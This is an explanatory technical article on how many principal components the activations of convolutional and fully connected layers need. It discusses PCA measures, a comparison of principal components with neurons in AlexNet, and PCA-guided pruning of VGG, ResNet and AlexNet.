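# How many principal components neural network activations need, in convolutional and fully connected layers

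## Activation spectra and how dimensions are counted

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the previous layer's outputs. A layer of 4,096 units therefore produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each image. This list, the layer's activation vector, is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many images give a cloud of points. The cloud is usually long in some directions and almost flat in others, because many units respond to overlapping features of an image and their activations rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and measures the cloud's spread along each. Researchers use it to estimate how much of a layer a person would have to study to understand it, and how much an engineer could remove. Both uses require counting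 dimensions, and the result depends about as much on the counting method as on the layer.

### Convolutional and fully connected layers in AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories), has both convolutional and fully connected layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of adjustable numbers called weights. Each filter slides over the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The filter's outputs over all positions form one channel. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every output of the previous layer.

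The table gives the sizes for a 224-by-224-pixel image, derived from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*.

| Layer | Length of one activation vector | Positions per image | Length of the whole layer, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 55 × 55 | 193,600 |
| conv2 | 192 | 27 × 27 | 139,968 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 64,896 |
| conv4 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 43,264 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 43,264 |
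| fc1 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
| fc2 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
| fc3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

After conv5, a pooling step shrinks the 13 × 13 grid to 6 × 6, so fc1 takes in 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 numbers and needs nearly 38 million weights. Fully connected layers generally hold most of the parameters in networks of this period. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, put their share at about 95% of the parameters and only 5–10% of the computation. PyTorch's code cites his paper as its source, but conv4 has 384 filters in the paper and 256 in the code, so anyone comparing component counts for that layer needs to know which version produced them.

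### PCA on a layer, step by step

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the method as replacing the original variables with uncorrelated ones, chosen in turn so that each has as much variance as possible. For a layer with d units, the method starts from a table with n rows, one per activation vector, and d columns, one per unit. In a fully connected layer, each image supplies one row. For convolutional layers, Garg, Panda and Roy (2019), in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, took a row from every position of every image, with one column per filter.

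The next step is centring: subtract from each column its own mean, so that the cloud sits around the origin. Then form the covariance matrix

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ,

where xᵢ is the i-th activation vector and m the mean vector. C has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries record how far pairs of units vary together.

An eigenvector of C is a direction v that the matrix only scales, Cv = λv. The scaling factor λ is called the eigenvalue and equals the variance of the activations along v. A d × d covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, which are the principal components (PCs). The activation spectrum is the list of their eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. The eigenvalues sum to the total variance of the individual units, so the j-th component accounts for a share λⱼ/Σλ of the total variance.

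When units are correlated, fewer PCs can hold most of the variance. For example, if two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1. The first PC, roughly the average of the two units, holds 95% of the variance, while either unit alone holds half.

### Four ways to describe a spectrum

The component count is the number of leading PCs whose shares of the variance add up to a chosen threshold. Garg and colleagues set the threshold at 99.9%, and in one of their illustrations 11 of 64 components reach it. Other researchers use 80%, 95% or 99%, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these values.

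Exact rank is the number of eigenvalues above zero. It needs no threshold, but it is close to useless on real activations, because a direction with a trace of variance counts as much as the first PC. The participation ratio is a softer version:

PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is D, the same as the rank. PR can never exceed the rank. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes PR. The measure came to neural networks from physics, and *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses it to avoid an arbitrary cut-off such as 95%. PR is still somewhat arbitrary, because it squares the eigenvalues in the denominator and so gives the largest ones the most weight.

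The power-law exponent describes the shape of the spectrum, not a number of dimensions. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, define it through λⱼ ∝ j^(−α), so a larger α means faster decay. At α = 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance; at α = 1.5, it has about a thirtieth. Real spectra follow a power law over a limited range of j at best, so the fitted α also depends on which eigenvalues are included.

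### One spectrum, several answers

If the spectrum of a 512-unit layer follows the law exactly, its eigenvalues are λⱼ = j^(−α) for j from 1 to 512. At α = 1 they add up to 6.8165, and 80% of that is 5.4532. The first 130 add up to 5.4486 and the first 131 to 5.4562, so reaching 80% takes 131 components. The squared eigenvalues add up to 1.6430, so the participation ratio is 6.8165²/1.6430, or about 28. The table's values for α = 1.5 are calculated the same way.

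| Measure | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 80% of the variance | 131 | 11 |
| Components for 95% | 364 | 87 |
| Components for 99% | 479 | 310 |
| Components for 99.9% | 509 | 484 |
| Participation ratio | 28.3 | 5.3 |
| Exact rank | 512 | 512 |

Whether the layer with α = 1.5 counts as low-rank depends on the threshold. It needs 2% of its dimensions to explain 80% of the variance, and 61% to explain 99%. The threshold also affects how different the two layers look. Their counts differ by a factor of twelve at 80%, but by only 5% at 99.9%. A strict threshold mostly measures the far end of the tail, where any slowly decaying spectrum requires nearly all the available directions.

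The participation ratio (PR) errs the other way. Chun and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that a number of leading components equal to PR typically explains 70–80% of the variance. At α = 1.5, PR is about 5 and the first five components explain 70%, so the rule just about holds. At α = 1, PR is about 28, but the first 28 components explain only 58%, so the rest are not negligible. A related measure, effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, whereas PR uses their squares. Effective rank is about 117 at α = 1 and 17 at α = 1.5. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to representations of text, explains that such gaps arise because entropy is more sensitive to a heavy tail.

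Layer width also affects the count. If the same two laws apply to 4,096 units instead of 512, the 80% count at α = 1.5 rises only from 11 to 13, because the extra components add very little variance. At α = 1 it rises from 131 to about 690, but falls as a fraction of the layer, from 26% to 17%. So a wide fully connected layer can use a smaller share of its dimensions than a narrow convolutional layer even if both spectra decay at the same rate.

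### Heavy tails in activations and in weights

A second literature that finds power laws in neural networks is easily confused with this one. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish their work on the spectrum of activations from that of Martin and colleagues (2021), who studied the spectra of weight matrices. The spectrum of a weight matrix can be computed without showing the network any images, while an activation spectrum depends on both the weights and the images.

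The spectrum of a layer's weights doesn't determine the spectrum of its activations, or vice versa. Before any nonlinearity, a fully connected layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so if the inputs have covariance Σ, the outputs have covariance WΣWᵀ. If W is a rotation, all its singular values are equal, but the outputs have the same spectrum as the inputs, including any heavy tail. If the inputs instead vary equally in all directions, the output spectrum is proportional to that of WWᵀ, and any heavy tail comes from the weights.

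Exponents for weights and activations are also not on the same scale, because work on weights usually fits the density of eigenvalues (how many fall near each size) rather than their decay by rank. A spectrum that decays by rank as j^(−α) has a density proportional to λ^(−(1 + 1/α)). An α of 1 therefore gives a density exponent of 2, while an α of 1.5, which means faster decay by rank, gives a smaller density exponent of 1.67.

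### Choices that change the count

For convolutional layers, the number of components depends most on what is treated as one activation vector. With one channel vector per position, conv5 in AlexNet can have at most 256 components. Flattening the whole map into one vector per image raises the maximum to 43,264. If a single channel varies independently at each of the 169 positions and all the others are constant, the per-position method finds one dimension. The flattened method finds 169, because it treats the same pattern in two places as two patterns. Per-position vectors suit the question of how many different filters a layer needs, but they make the comparison with fully connected layers uneven. Each conv5 vector then describes part of an image, while each fc1 vector describes all of it, so differences between sky and grass within one photograph count as variance only in conv5.

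Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, drew one random position from each of one million images, because always using the centre would have favoured whatever photographers put in the middle of the frame. They also stayed one position away from the border, where artefacts arise. They thought far fewer images would probably have been enough.

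Most layers apply a nonlinearity to their sums, and PCA can use the values from before or after it. In AlexNet the nonlinearity is the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Garg and colleagues used the values from before the nonlinearity. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* computes the participation ratio for both, in networks with a different nonlinearity. The sums before the rectifier are a linear function of the layer's inputs (plus a constant), so their rank cannot exceed that of the inputs, but the rectifier can add dimensions. For example, if two units compute x and −x, where x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, all points lie on one line before the rectifier and the second eigenvalue is zero. Afterwards the points lie on two perpendicular half-lines, and the second component holds 9% of the variance. The rectifier therefore raises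 the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance from one to two, while the number needed for 80% stays at one.

The number of components also depends on how the units are scaled. PCA on raw activations gives units with large variance more influence. Many analysts in other fields first divide every variable by its standard deviation, which amounts to using the correlation matrix. *Seven confluence principles*, a case study from chemistry, uses three variables to show that doubling one of them changes the result of raw PCA but not of standardised PCA. If the 512 units of the earlier example were uncorrelated, with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, raw PCA would need 131 components for 80% of the variance. Standardised PCA would need 410, because every unit would count equally. One argument for using raw activations is that the next layer receives them. But in a network with rectifiers,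 doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the raw spectrum without changing any prediction.

A dimension count can be misleading if the activations are not centred first. Activations after a rectifier are never negative, so their mean usually lies well away from the origin. If the squared length of the mean vector is four times the total variance, then one direction, close to the mean, holds at least 80% of the uncentred total, and the 80% count is 1 whatever the centred spectrum looks like. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports that the mean direction dominates its text data in this way, and centres the data for that reason. Ghosh and colleagues print a covariance formula that does not subtract the mean. Leaving the mean in affects a fitted exponent less than a count, provided the fit excludes the first few eigenvalues.

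The number of samples limits how many components can be found. Centred vectors add up to zero, so n of them span at most n − 1 dimensions, and 1,000 images give at most 999 components in a layer of 4,096 units. Garg and colleagues found about 100 samples per filter sufficient. In a convolutional layer each position counts as a sample, so conv1, with 64 filters and 3,025 positions per image, would reach that ratio with three images. Three images would represent photographs in general poorly, though, and neighbouring positions share most of their pixels. The same ratio for fc1 would require 409,600 separate images.

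Well below the hard limit there is still a bias. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio measured on P inputs and Q units sampled from a larger population:

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true).

The rule assumes large numbers and activation vectors of similar length. When an experiment records every unit of a layer, as is usual in artificial networks, the 1/Q term effectively drops out. A layer with a true ratio of 200 would then have a measured ratio of about 67 with 100 images. The bias arises because the standard formula averages over pairs of inputs and includes each input paired with itself, which is always a perfect match. Chun and colleagues remove these self-pairs, and on synthetic data with a known dimension of 50, their corrected estimate stays close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested the language model Llama 3, using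 up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages and 4,096 units per layer. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but it still rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern. Comparisons between layers on the same sample are therefore more reliable than absolute values.

Published counts for AlexNet show how much such choices can change the result. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, needed 42 components for 80% of the variance in fc1, while *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unneeded units, reports 2,234 of 4,096 for 95% in the next layer, fc2 (which it calls fc7). The different thresholds explain only part of this gap. If the spectrum followed a single power law with 80% of the variance in 42 of 4,096 components, reaching 95% would take roughly 600. The rest of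 the gap must come from the difference in layer, the sampling, or a spectrum that does not follow a single power law.

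## AlexNet: principal components compared with neurons

People who want to understand a layer usually look at its neurons (units in a fully connected layer, channels in a convolutional one). Dey and colleagues tested whether principal components (PCs) would serve better in AlexNet. The figure of 42 components for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc1, comes from their study.

Dey and colleagues judge an explanation by its completeness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the network does, and its interpretability, meaning how much sense it makes to a person. It is hard to have both. For example, the equation a layer computes is a complete explanation of that layer, but few people would learn much by reading it. Methods that explain one neuron at a time give up some completeness to be easier to understand. Dey and colleagues argue that these methods do badly by both standards in AlexNet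 because its representations are distributed, meaning that several neurons fire together to represent one thing.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but an earlier version, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021), already compares PCs with neurons in AlexNet. An online demo for the 2025 version also covers three newer image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), but it shows only PCs for those, and the measurements comparing PCs with neurons cover only AlexNet.

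### Sampling a layer and displaying its directions

Dey and colleagues run ImageNet images through a pretrained AlexNet and take one activation vector at random from each image, before the nonlinearity. If they used all 1.2 million training images, fc1 had about 290 vectors for each of its 4,096 units, so a shortage of samples is unlikely to have distorted its principal component count.

They then fit principal components (PCs) to each layer's activation vectors. Neurons require no fitting because each is already an axis of the activation space. Both the PCs and the neurons are ranked from highest to lowest variance.

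To show what a direction represents, they space points evenly along it, from the lowest value to the highest. For each point, they find the image patches whose activation vectors are closest to it in Euclidean distance. Each patch is the size of the layer's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect one activation. They arrange the patches in a row, which would run from dark to light if the direction tracked brightness.

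The more familiar way to illustrate a neuron is activation maximisation, which searches for the image that maximises the neuron's output. Dey and colleagues avoid it because it makes the effect of a single direction harder to isolate. In their 2020 workshop paper, they used a third method, adjusting a synthetic image until its activations pointed in the same direction as the target vector, whatever their length.

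### 42 components or 2,782 neurons

In fc1, the first 42 PCs (1% of the layer's dimensions) explain 80% of the variance, while Dey and colleagues needed the 2,782 highest-variance neurons (68% of the layer) to explain as much. At the 2020 paper's estimate of about two minutes to interpret one direction by eye, the 42 PCs would take less than an hour and a half and the 2,782 neurons about 93 hours.

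The first k PCs always capture at least as much variance as any k neurons, because no other set of k perpendicular directions can capture more, and k neurons are one such set. The comparison's only finding is therefore how much more variance the PCs capture.

Part of the gap arises because the variance in fc1 is spread fairly evenly over the neurons, with no small group accounting for most of it. If all 4,096 neurons had the same variance, it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the total, not far above the actual 2,782. Those top 2,782 neurons have on average only 1.9 times the variance of the other 1,314.

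The rest comes from correlation, which need not be strong. For neurons of equal variance, the average squared correlation over all pairs (including each neuron with itself) is one divided by the participation ratio. If 42 PCs hold 80% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most 42/0.8², or about 66. In a layer at that limit, the typical correlation between two neurons is only about 0.12. Comparing fc1's neurons two at a time might therefore reveal little structure, even if 42 directions hold most of the layer's variance.

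The neuron count also has a weakness, because it measures only each neuron's own variance, although a neuron also carries information about the neurons it is correlated with. Suppose 4,096 neurons all have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the number of directions needed for 80% of the variance.

| What counts as explained | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| Variance along the leading PCs | 1 |
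| Each chosen neuron's own variance | 3,277 |
| All variance that a linear fit can predict from the chosen neurons | 64 |

Sixty-four neurons are still many more than one PC, but most of the gap is gone. The correlations in fc1 are surely less uniform than in this example, so we can't use it to estimate the number for the real layer. But it suggests that 2,782 overstates how many neurons someone would need to know about to largely predict the rest.

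Recording activations before the nonlinearity also affects how neurons rank. If two neurons have normally distributed inputs to the rectifier with the same variance, one centred on zero and the other two standard deviations below it, they rank equally before the rectifier. Afterwards, the first has about 60 times the variance of the second, which outputs zero for almost every image. Ranking neurons by their variance before the rectifier can therefore put neurons near the top that rarely send a signal to the next layer, and ranking them by their variance after it could give quite a different neuron count.

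The 42 components in fc1 are also only the number needed for 80% of the variance, not the layer's full dimensionality. Dey and colleagues mark the counts for both 80% and 99% on their plot of each layer, and use fc1 at 80% as their example. If the variances followed a single power law with 80% of the total in 42 of 4,096 components, its exponent would be about 1.33. Reaching 99% would then take roughly 2,500 components, or 61% of the layer, and the participation ratio would be about 9. The real spectrum may well fall faster or slower in its tail. Still, the 95% counts in *NISP* are a reason not to assume that fully connected layers have short tails. The paper reports a high count for AlexNet's fc2, and 120 of 500 components for a fully connected layer of LeNet, a much smaller network.

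### Absolute counts and shares of layer width

AlexNet's layers differ so much in width that principal components as a share of neurons can't be compared directly between fc1 and the convolutional layers. In fc1, the share is 42 out of 4,096, or about 1%, which makes the layer look extremely compact. The table, calculated from the widths alone, shows what each layer could have produced.

| Layer | Width | Share if one PC were enough | Share if it took 42 PCs | Most PCs that 80% could ever take |
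|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 1.6% | 66% | 52 |
| conv2 | 192 | 0.5% | 22% | 154 |
| conv3 | 384 | 0.3% | 11% | 308 |
| conv4, conv5 | 256 | 0.4% | 16% | 205 |
| fc1, fc2 | 4,096 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 3,277 |
| fc3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.2% | 800 |

Conv1's share could not be as low as fc1's, however its variance was distributed, because even one component is 1.6% of the layer's total. Conv4 or conv5 would match fc1's share only if two components held 80% of the variance.

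Absolute counts suggest the opposite. Conv1 has only 64 directions, so it needs at most 52 components to reach the 80% threshold, even if all directions vary equally and the layer has no structure. That is only ten more than fc1 needs. Fc1's 42 components, out of a possible 3,277, are therefore much stronger evidence of structure than a low count in a narrow layer.

If conv5 followed the power law fitted to fc1 above, it would need 21 of its 256 components, or 8%. That is half as many components as fc1 needs but eight times the share of the layer's width, with the same rate of decay. Evidence that fully connected layers are low-rank and convolutional layers are not would therefore have to show a larger difference than width alone produces.

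Labour is simpler to compare because it depends on the absolute count. Studying 42 rows of patches takes a person the same time whether the layer has 256 channels or 4,096 units. The time saved, however, depends on the size of the layer. Looking at all 64 channels in conv1 takes about two hours at two minutes each, so even a very good set of PCs can't save much time.

### Removing components and removing neurons

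A direction can have high variance without affecting the network's output. For example, overall brightness could be the first PC but have no effect on classification if the next layer's weights cancelled it out. Dey and colleagues therefore used ablation as a second measure of completeness. They removed directions one after another, from highest variance to lowest, and tracked how far the network's top-1 accuracy fell on ImageNet's validation images. They also removed the directions in the reverse order.

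In its common form, ablation replaces the activation vector a by

a − ((a − m) · v) v,

where m is the mean activation vector and v the direction to remove. Every image then has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. If v is a neuron's axis, only that neuron changes. If v is a PC, all the neurons that contribute to it change at once.

In most of AlexNet's layers, removing the top PCs hurt accuracy more than removing the top neurons. PCA doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't use the labels or the later layers, so the result is better evidence than the variance counts. In the other layers, removing the top neurons hurt accuracy at least as much even though it removed no more variance, so variance is a poor guide to what the network uses in those layers.

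But ablation isn't fully independent of variance, because removing PCs removes more variance than removing the same number of neurons. In fc1, removing 42 PCs removes 80% of the variance. It takes 2,782 neurons to reach 80%, so the top 42 can hold at most about 38%, and they hold little more than 1% if the variance is spread evenly among those 2,782. Removing the PCs therefore removes at least twice as much variance, and possibly sixty times as much, so one would expect it to do more harm regardless of what the directions represent.

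Comparing cuts of equal variance, 42 PCs against 2,782 neurons, would remove this advantage, but the comparison would still be affected by redundancy among neurons. In the earlier example, where every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.8, removing 3,277 neurons leaves 819 that still carry almost all of the shared signal. Removing the first PC erases that signal from all 4,096 neurons, and the other PCs can't replace it because their values are uncorrelated with it. This supports what Dey and colleagues say about distributed representations, but it is weaker support for PCs in particular, because removing any direction that follows the shared signal would have the same effect.

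*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) scores a set of directions by how well they preserve the network's predictions. It proves that PCs, the directions of highest variance, get the best possible score under certain conditions. The main condition is that the rest of the network is an isometry, meaning that two outputs are as far apart as the activation vectors that produced them. The proof also assumes that the network's output matches the correct label for every image. The paper describes these assumptions as extremely stringent.

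AlexNet doesn't meet these conditions. Its rectifiers map both −1 and −2 to zero, which erases the distance between them, and the network misclassifies many images. So the directions that best reconstruct a layer may not be the ones that best preserve the network's predictions. The ablation result for most layers suggests that these two sets of directions overlap a good deal in AlexNet, but a method that chose directions by their effect on the output might need fewer than PCA.

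Rescaling a neuron's weights can change the spectrum without changing any prediction, so two copies of AlexNet that make the same predictions could give different ablation curves, both for PCs and for neurons ranked by variance.

### Telling an ordered row from a shuffled one

In the 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues judged for themselves what was changing along each row of images. They called this subjective and warned of confirmation bias, since a researcher who expects to see edges rotate is more likely to see it. In the 2025 study, they instead showed 22 participants two versions of the row for a PC or a neuron, one in its proper order and one shuffled, and asked them to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. A participant who saw no pattern would be right half the time by guessing.

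On average, the 22 participants did better with PCs than with neurons in all eight layers of AlexNet, and the gap was largest in conv2, fc1 and fc2. The group was small, but the consistency across layers is some evidence of a real difference. If PCs and neurons were equal and the layers were independent tests, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all eight favouring PCs. The layers are not quite independent if the same people judged all of them.

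The task measures continuity. A participant can see that a row runs smoothly from one end to the other without being able to name what changes. The row might mix two or three attributes that vary together, such as a bluer colour and a softer texture, and still be easy to tell from a shuffled one. Dey and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that continuity is the defining feature of these displays. Being able to tell the real order from a random one is necessary for interpreting the direction but not sufficient, so a high score shows only that a row meets a minimum requirement.

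The display may also favour directions with high variance. To illustrate a point on a neuron's axis, a patch has to match the target in all 4,096 coordinates, not only in the one that varies along the row. The squared distance is

(mismatch along the chosen direction)² + (mismatch in all other directions)².

When no patch matches exactly, the second term can outweigh the first. If the neuron's range is small compared with the mismatch elsewhere, the same few patches will be closest to every point on the line, and the row will have no visible order. This is less likely for a PC with a long range. In fc1, each of the first 42 PCs has on average 66 times the variance of one of the top 2,782 neurons, so activations spread about eight times as far along it.

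This would help explain why the gap was so wide in fc1 and fc2, where each neuron holds a tiny part of the variance. It doesn't explain conv2, which has half as many channels as conv3 but showed a larger gap. Either conv2's channels must be hard to read one at a time, or its PCs must be unusually easy to read.

The choice of display also limits how far the result applies to existing work on neurons. Researchers who study single neurons usually look at the images that activate a neuron most, and they often pick neurons that respond to something recognisable. This study ranked neurons by variance and showed participants a different kind of display. A neuron that fires strongly only for dog faces might rank low and have a row that is hard to interpret, yet be easy to describe from its top ten images.

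Other work on AlexNet suggests the opposite. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that fewer distinct visual concepts lined up with single directions in conv5 as the directions rotated away from the neurons. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* treats the poor interpretability of PCs as a major bottleneck, because PCA picks directions to reduce reconstruction error rather than to carry meaning. These claims can be true alongside the user study, because a direction may change smoothly from end to end and still match no concept that people have a word for.

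### The limits of a linear basis

Dey and colleagues conclude that explanation methods for networks like AlexNet should stop using neurons as their basis and use one that accounts for the distributed code, such as PCs. The evidence for moving away from neurons is stronger than the evidence for choosing PCs. The even spread of variance over neurons, the ablation curves and the user study all suggest that a high-variance neuron in AlexNet is seldom a good summary of its layer, but none of them compares PCs with other ways of combining neurons.

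*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, a conference abstract on ResNet-50, traces the fully trained network's PCs and its single neurons back through training. The PCs formed in a clear order, and those with the most variance were almost complete early on. This suggests the ranking by variance reflects something about how the network learns, at least in that architecture. The result is not evidence about whether people can interpret the PCs.

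Dey and colleagues describe PCA as a linear view of activations that lie on curved surfaces, and as far from the ideal decomposition. For example, as an edge turns through all its angles, the activations of a set of edge detectors trace a loop. A loop doesn't fit along one straight direction, so the angle takes up at least two PCs, and no single PC represents it. In the 2020 tests on artificial edge filters, angle was the one built-in attribute that PCA missed. PCs must also be perpendicular to each other, even though the attributes that a network represents may not be.

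They suggest sparse autoencoders for future work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a set of learned directions, using only a few of them for any one input. The directions don't have to be perpendicular and aren't ranked by variance, but there are usually more of them than the layer has units. In fc1, a few dozen directions might be enough to account for the activations from a single photograph, but a person would have to study thousands to understand the layer.

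## Component counts used to shrink VGG, ResNet and AlexNet

A layer that uses few of its dimensions is probably larger than it needs to be. Between 2017 and 2022, several groups used PCA to find such layers, in order to make image classifiers smaller and reduce the compute they need. The networks are old, but some of the papers cover every convolutional layer of a network. The researchers also cut a layer to the size given by the count, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost, which a variance count alone does not show.

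### From single filters to a component count

Garg and colleagues began with a three-layer network with 32 filters in its first layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten categories. At each step, they tried removing every remaining filter in turn, retrained the network each time, and dropped the filter whose removal did the least harm. After retraining, a surviving filter often took on the pattern of the removed one, such as a diagonal checkerboard.

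Garg and colleagues then tried to predict which remaining filter would change most during retraining by picking the one most correlated with the removed filter. This often failed because several filters had together taken on the removed filter's pattern, although each was only weakly correlated with it. Since retraining can recreate a filter's pattern in other filters, they concluded that a filter has no fixed importance of its own and decided to measure the dimension of the space that all the filters span.

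Each layer's new width is the number of principal components that hold 99.9% of the variance in its activations. This threshold was chosen by trial because it usually lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point to one point. A new network with these widths is then given random weights and trained once.

They also use the counts to choose the number of layers. They reason that each layer should spread the data over more dimensions until a flat boundary can separate the categories, so they remove any layer that needs no more components than the one before it.

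### The same architecture on small and large images

VGG networks are stacks of convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, arranged in five blocks with a pooling step between them. The table lists Garg and colleagues' counts for each layer, in order. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Block | Filters per layer | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
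| 1 | 64 | 11, 42 | 11, 45 | 6, 30 |
| 2 | 128 | 103, 118 | 97, 114 | 49, 100 |
| 3 | 256 | 238, 249, 249 | 231, 241, 245, 242 | 169, 189, 205, 210 |
| 4 | 512 | 424, 271, 160 | 473, 388, 146, 92 | 400, 455, 480, 490 |
| 5 | 512 | 36, 38, 42 | 31, 39, 42, 212 | 492, 492, 492, 492 |

The first layer's counts are low partly because a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has only 27 inputs, so 64 such filters can produce at most 27 dimensions before the nonlinearity. Neighbouring pixels are also very similar, which lowers the count further.

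In the later blocks, the number of components needed depends more on the data than on the architecture. VGG-19 needs 492 of 512 components in its last block on ImageNet, but only 31 to 42 in three of that block's four layers on CIFAR-100. Convolutional layers can therefore be nearly full-rank or extremely low-rank, even at a strict 99.9% threshold.

A shortage of samples does not explain the low counts. By the last block, four pooling steps have reduced a 32 × 32 image to a 2 × 2 grid, so each image supplies four activation vectors. Garg and colleagues recommend 100 samples per filter, which requires 12,800 of the 50,000 training images. The grid is so small, however, that a 3 × 3 filter covers all of it from any position, so these layers work much like fully connected ones. On ImageNet, the grid in the last block is still 14 × 14.

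AlexNet's counts lie in between. On CIFAR-100, its five convolutional layers need 44 of 64 components, 119 of 192, 304 of 384, 251 of 256 and 230 of 256. These are 69%, 62%, 79%, 98% and 90% of the layers' widths. The counts aren't comparable with the 42 components in fc1, which were measured on ImageNet with a threshold of 80%.

The layers with high counts could still have steep spectra. If the variances followed a power law with an exponent of 1.42, a 512-filter layer would need 493 components for 99.9% of the variance but only 16 for 80%. The last ImageNet layers could therefore look compact at the 80% threshold, which gave 42 for fc1. The low counts are much more informative. Fitting 99.9% of the variance into about 40 of 512 components would take an exponent above 2.6, so those layers do have a short tail.

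### Accuracy after retraining

Cutting every layer to its count cost about one percentage point of accuracy at most.

| Network and data | Original | Widths cut | Layers removed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.07% | 93.76% | 93.36% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 72.09% | 71.59% | 73.03% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.77% | 41.74% | 41.66% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 74.24% | 74.00% | none removed |

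This is good evidence that the extra filters were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the counts are right. The new network starts from random weights, so it has room for as many components as PCA found but keeps none of them. The smaller networks might have done as well with quite different widths. VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 lost nine of its 16 convolutional layers, including one with a count of 388, and was more accurate than the original. Garg and colleagues did not train networks of equal size with widths chosen in some other way, which would have shown how much PCA contributed.

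Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the variance threshold decreased, which suggests that the threshold is at least a usable way to trade accuracy for a smaller network. The tests of VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 had to stop at 80%, because a lower threshold left some layers with no filters. The algorithm counts components only while their cumulative variance is below the threshold, so a count of zero means that the first component alone exceeds it. Some layers therefore need only one or two components to explain most of their variance, although every layer of this network needs at least 11 to explain 99.9%.

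MobileNet, a network designed to be small, gave the most extreme counts. Garg and colleagues couldn't apply PCA to the original because half of its layers use a separate filter for each channel, so they trained a version with ordinary filters. In that version, some layers of 512 filters needed only 2 components. The network with reduced widths reached 91.33% accuracy, which was higher than the original MobileNet's 90.25% but 0.84 points below the 92.17% of the version with ordinary filters.

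Two networks with equal accuracy can also compute different things. *NISP*, whose method removes individual neurons and then retrains, compared the original AlexNet with its pruned version on ImageNet's validation images and found that the two gave the same top answer for only 85.9% of them. Apparently, a layer can lose directions that affect one prediction in seven without much change in overall accuracy.

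### Where counts rise and fall at 99%

A related group at Purdue University used the same kind of count to decide which layers of a binary network should get more bits (Chakraborty, Roy and colleagues, 2019, *Constructing Energy-efficient Mixed-precision Neural Networks through Principal Component Analysis for Edge Intelligence*). In a binary network, weights and activations in all but the first and last layers take only two values, which saves a great deal of energy but reduces accuracy. For each layer, the group counted the principal components that hold 99% of the variance before the nonlinearity. If the count exceeded the previous layer's by more than a set margin, the layer got two or four bits per value instead of one.

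The layers they selected show where the counts jump. The numbering starts from the first convolutional layer.

| Network and data | Margin | Layers with a larger rise | Layers where the width doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 8, 9, 14, 15 | 8, 14 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 12, 13, 22, 23, 24 | 12, 22 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30 | 6, 10, 14, 15 | 6, 10, 14 |
| VGG-15, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 3, 5, 8 | 3, 5, 8 |

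Most of the rise in component count with depth follows the increase in layer width. In the ResNets, the count keeps rising for a layer or two after the width doubles, then declines until the next doubling. In VGG-15, it stays nearly flat between doublings. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained ResNet-20 from four different random starts, the large jumps at layers 8, 9, 14 and 15 appeared every time, while smaller jumps appeared in only some runs.

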